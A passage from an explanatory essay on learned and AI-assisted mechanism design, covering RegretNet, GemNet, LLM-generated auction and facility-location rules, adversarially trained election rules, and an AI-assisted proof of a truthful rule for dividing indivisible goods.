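RegretNet, an influential example, takes everyone's bids and computes each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item. Training searches for profitable lies and penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying. Regret ends up close to zero but not exactly zero. Curry and colleagues warn that even a small gain from lying may change bids a lot, and that a few rare types might have large gains that testing does not find.

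GemNet, a later system, is exactly truthful. For each bidder, it produces a menu of items and prices that depends only on the others' bids, and the bidder gets whatever they like best on the menu. VCG makes Ann honest in the same way, by offering her prices she can't influence. But several bidders might choose the same item, so GemNet then adjusts the prices until their choices never conflict.

Researchers have relaxed parts of the quasilinear assumption. Curry and colleagues cite an extension to bidders with budgets, and *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) tests learned payment rules with bidders who avoid or seek risk. But as of early 2025, Curry and colleagues knew of no important market that used methods this general.

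A network's calculations are as hard to explain as a large table. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to audit a trained network in a setting with quasilinear bidders. They break its internal activity into 512 features, at most 32 of which are active for any bidder and item. They then weaken or strengthen one feature at a time and keep those that reliably move an outcome, such as revenue, in the predicted direction. This can help an auditor see why the network charged a certain price, but it doesn't prove that bidders can never gain by lying.

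*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework* has a language model write the auction as program code instead. Other code then repairs any rule that isn't truthful. For example, in a single-item auction, a winner must still win after raising their bid. If a rule violates this, the repair raises the winner's price to the level above which they always win, which may leave the item unsold more often. The method rediscovered known auctions, but it too relies on payments.

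Theorists can also get ideas from computed rules, as Conitzer and Sandholm hoped. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) used a neural network to find good selling rules for small cases, guessed the general rule from them, and then proved it optimal.

### Learned rules without payments

Some recent work stays closer to the 2002 proposal. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains one neural network to choose winners that give voters a high total utility, and another to vote strategically against it. This requires neither money nor quasilinear utility. But if voters may have any ranking of three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to every deterministic rule the training could produce. Training can reduce how often voters gain by lying without removing every opportunity to do so.

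*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for rules that place facilities such as bus stops on a line. A language model writes short programs, and a test scores each one by how far people have to travel, with a large penalty if any of the lies tested benefits the person telling it. The model then writes variations on the best programs. For a single facility, the search always found a version of the median rule. For two facilities and five people spread evenly along the line, one of whom counted five times as much as the others, it found a rule with an average distance of 0.0524 of the line's length. A neural network's rule averaged 0.0538, and the best possible placement, which isn't truthful, averaged 0.0438.

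People can read the winning program, and doing so revealed that it is truthful only for the setting it was made for. It splits the participants into a western and an eastern half and puts a stop at the weighted median of each. In the setting of the search, this always put the stops at the first and fourth houses from one end, which is truthful. But suppose six people live at 0, 100, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 metres, and the three westernmost count five times as much as the others. The stops go to 100 and 1,200, so the person at 1,000 walks 200 metres. If that person claims to live at 1,110, they join the eastern half, their weight pulls its stop to 1,110, and they walk only 110 metres.

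AI can also help to find general rules with proofs. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for dividing indivisible goods among $n$ people without payments. Each person nominates their $n-1$ favourite goods. Their chance of getting a good starts at $1/n$, rises by $1/n$ if they nominate it, and falls by $1/(n(n-1))$ for each other person who nominates it. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a sunny plot and a shady plot. If Ann nominates the sunny plot and Ben the shady one, each is certain to get the plot they nominated. If both nominate the sunny plot, each has an even chance of getting either plot. A person's report changes their own chances only by raising them for the goods they nominate, so on average they do best by nominating the goods they value most.

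It is hard to draw lots with exactly these chances without leaving someone badly off in some draw. The standard is a person's *maximin share*, the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and receiving the one they liked least. The new rule gives everyone at least a sixth of this share in every draw, however many people and goods there are. Even with just two people, when there are ten goods, no deterministic truthful rule that allocates all the goods can guarantee each person more than a fifth of their share, and this limit falls as the number of goods grows.

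OpenAI's models drafted a version of the mechanism and a proof that it guarantees a seventh. The researchers reworked the argument and raised the guarantee to 2/13. GPT-6 Pro then found that the new version guarantees a sixth. The mechanism uses no payments, so the proof doesn't need quasilinear utility. It does assume that the value of several goods is the sum of their separate values, and that people judge a lottery by its average value, which is the risk neutrality assumption that Conitzer and Sandholm criticised.
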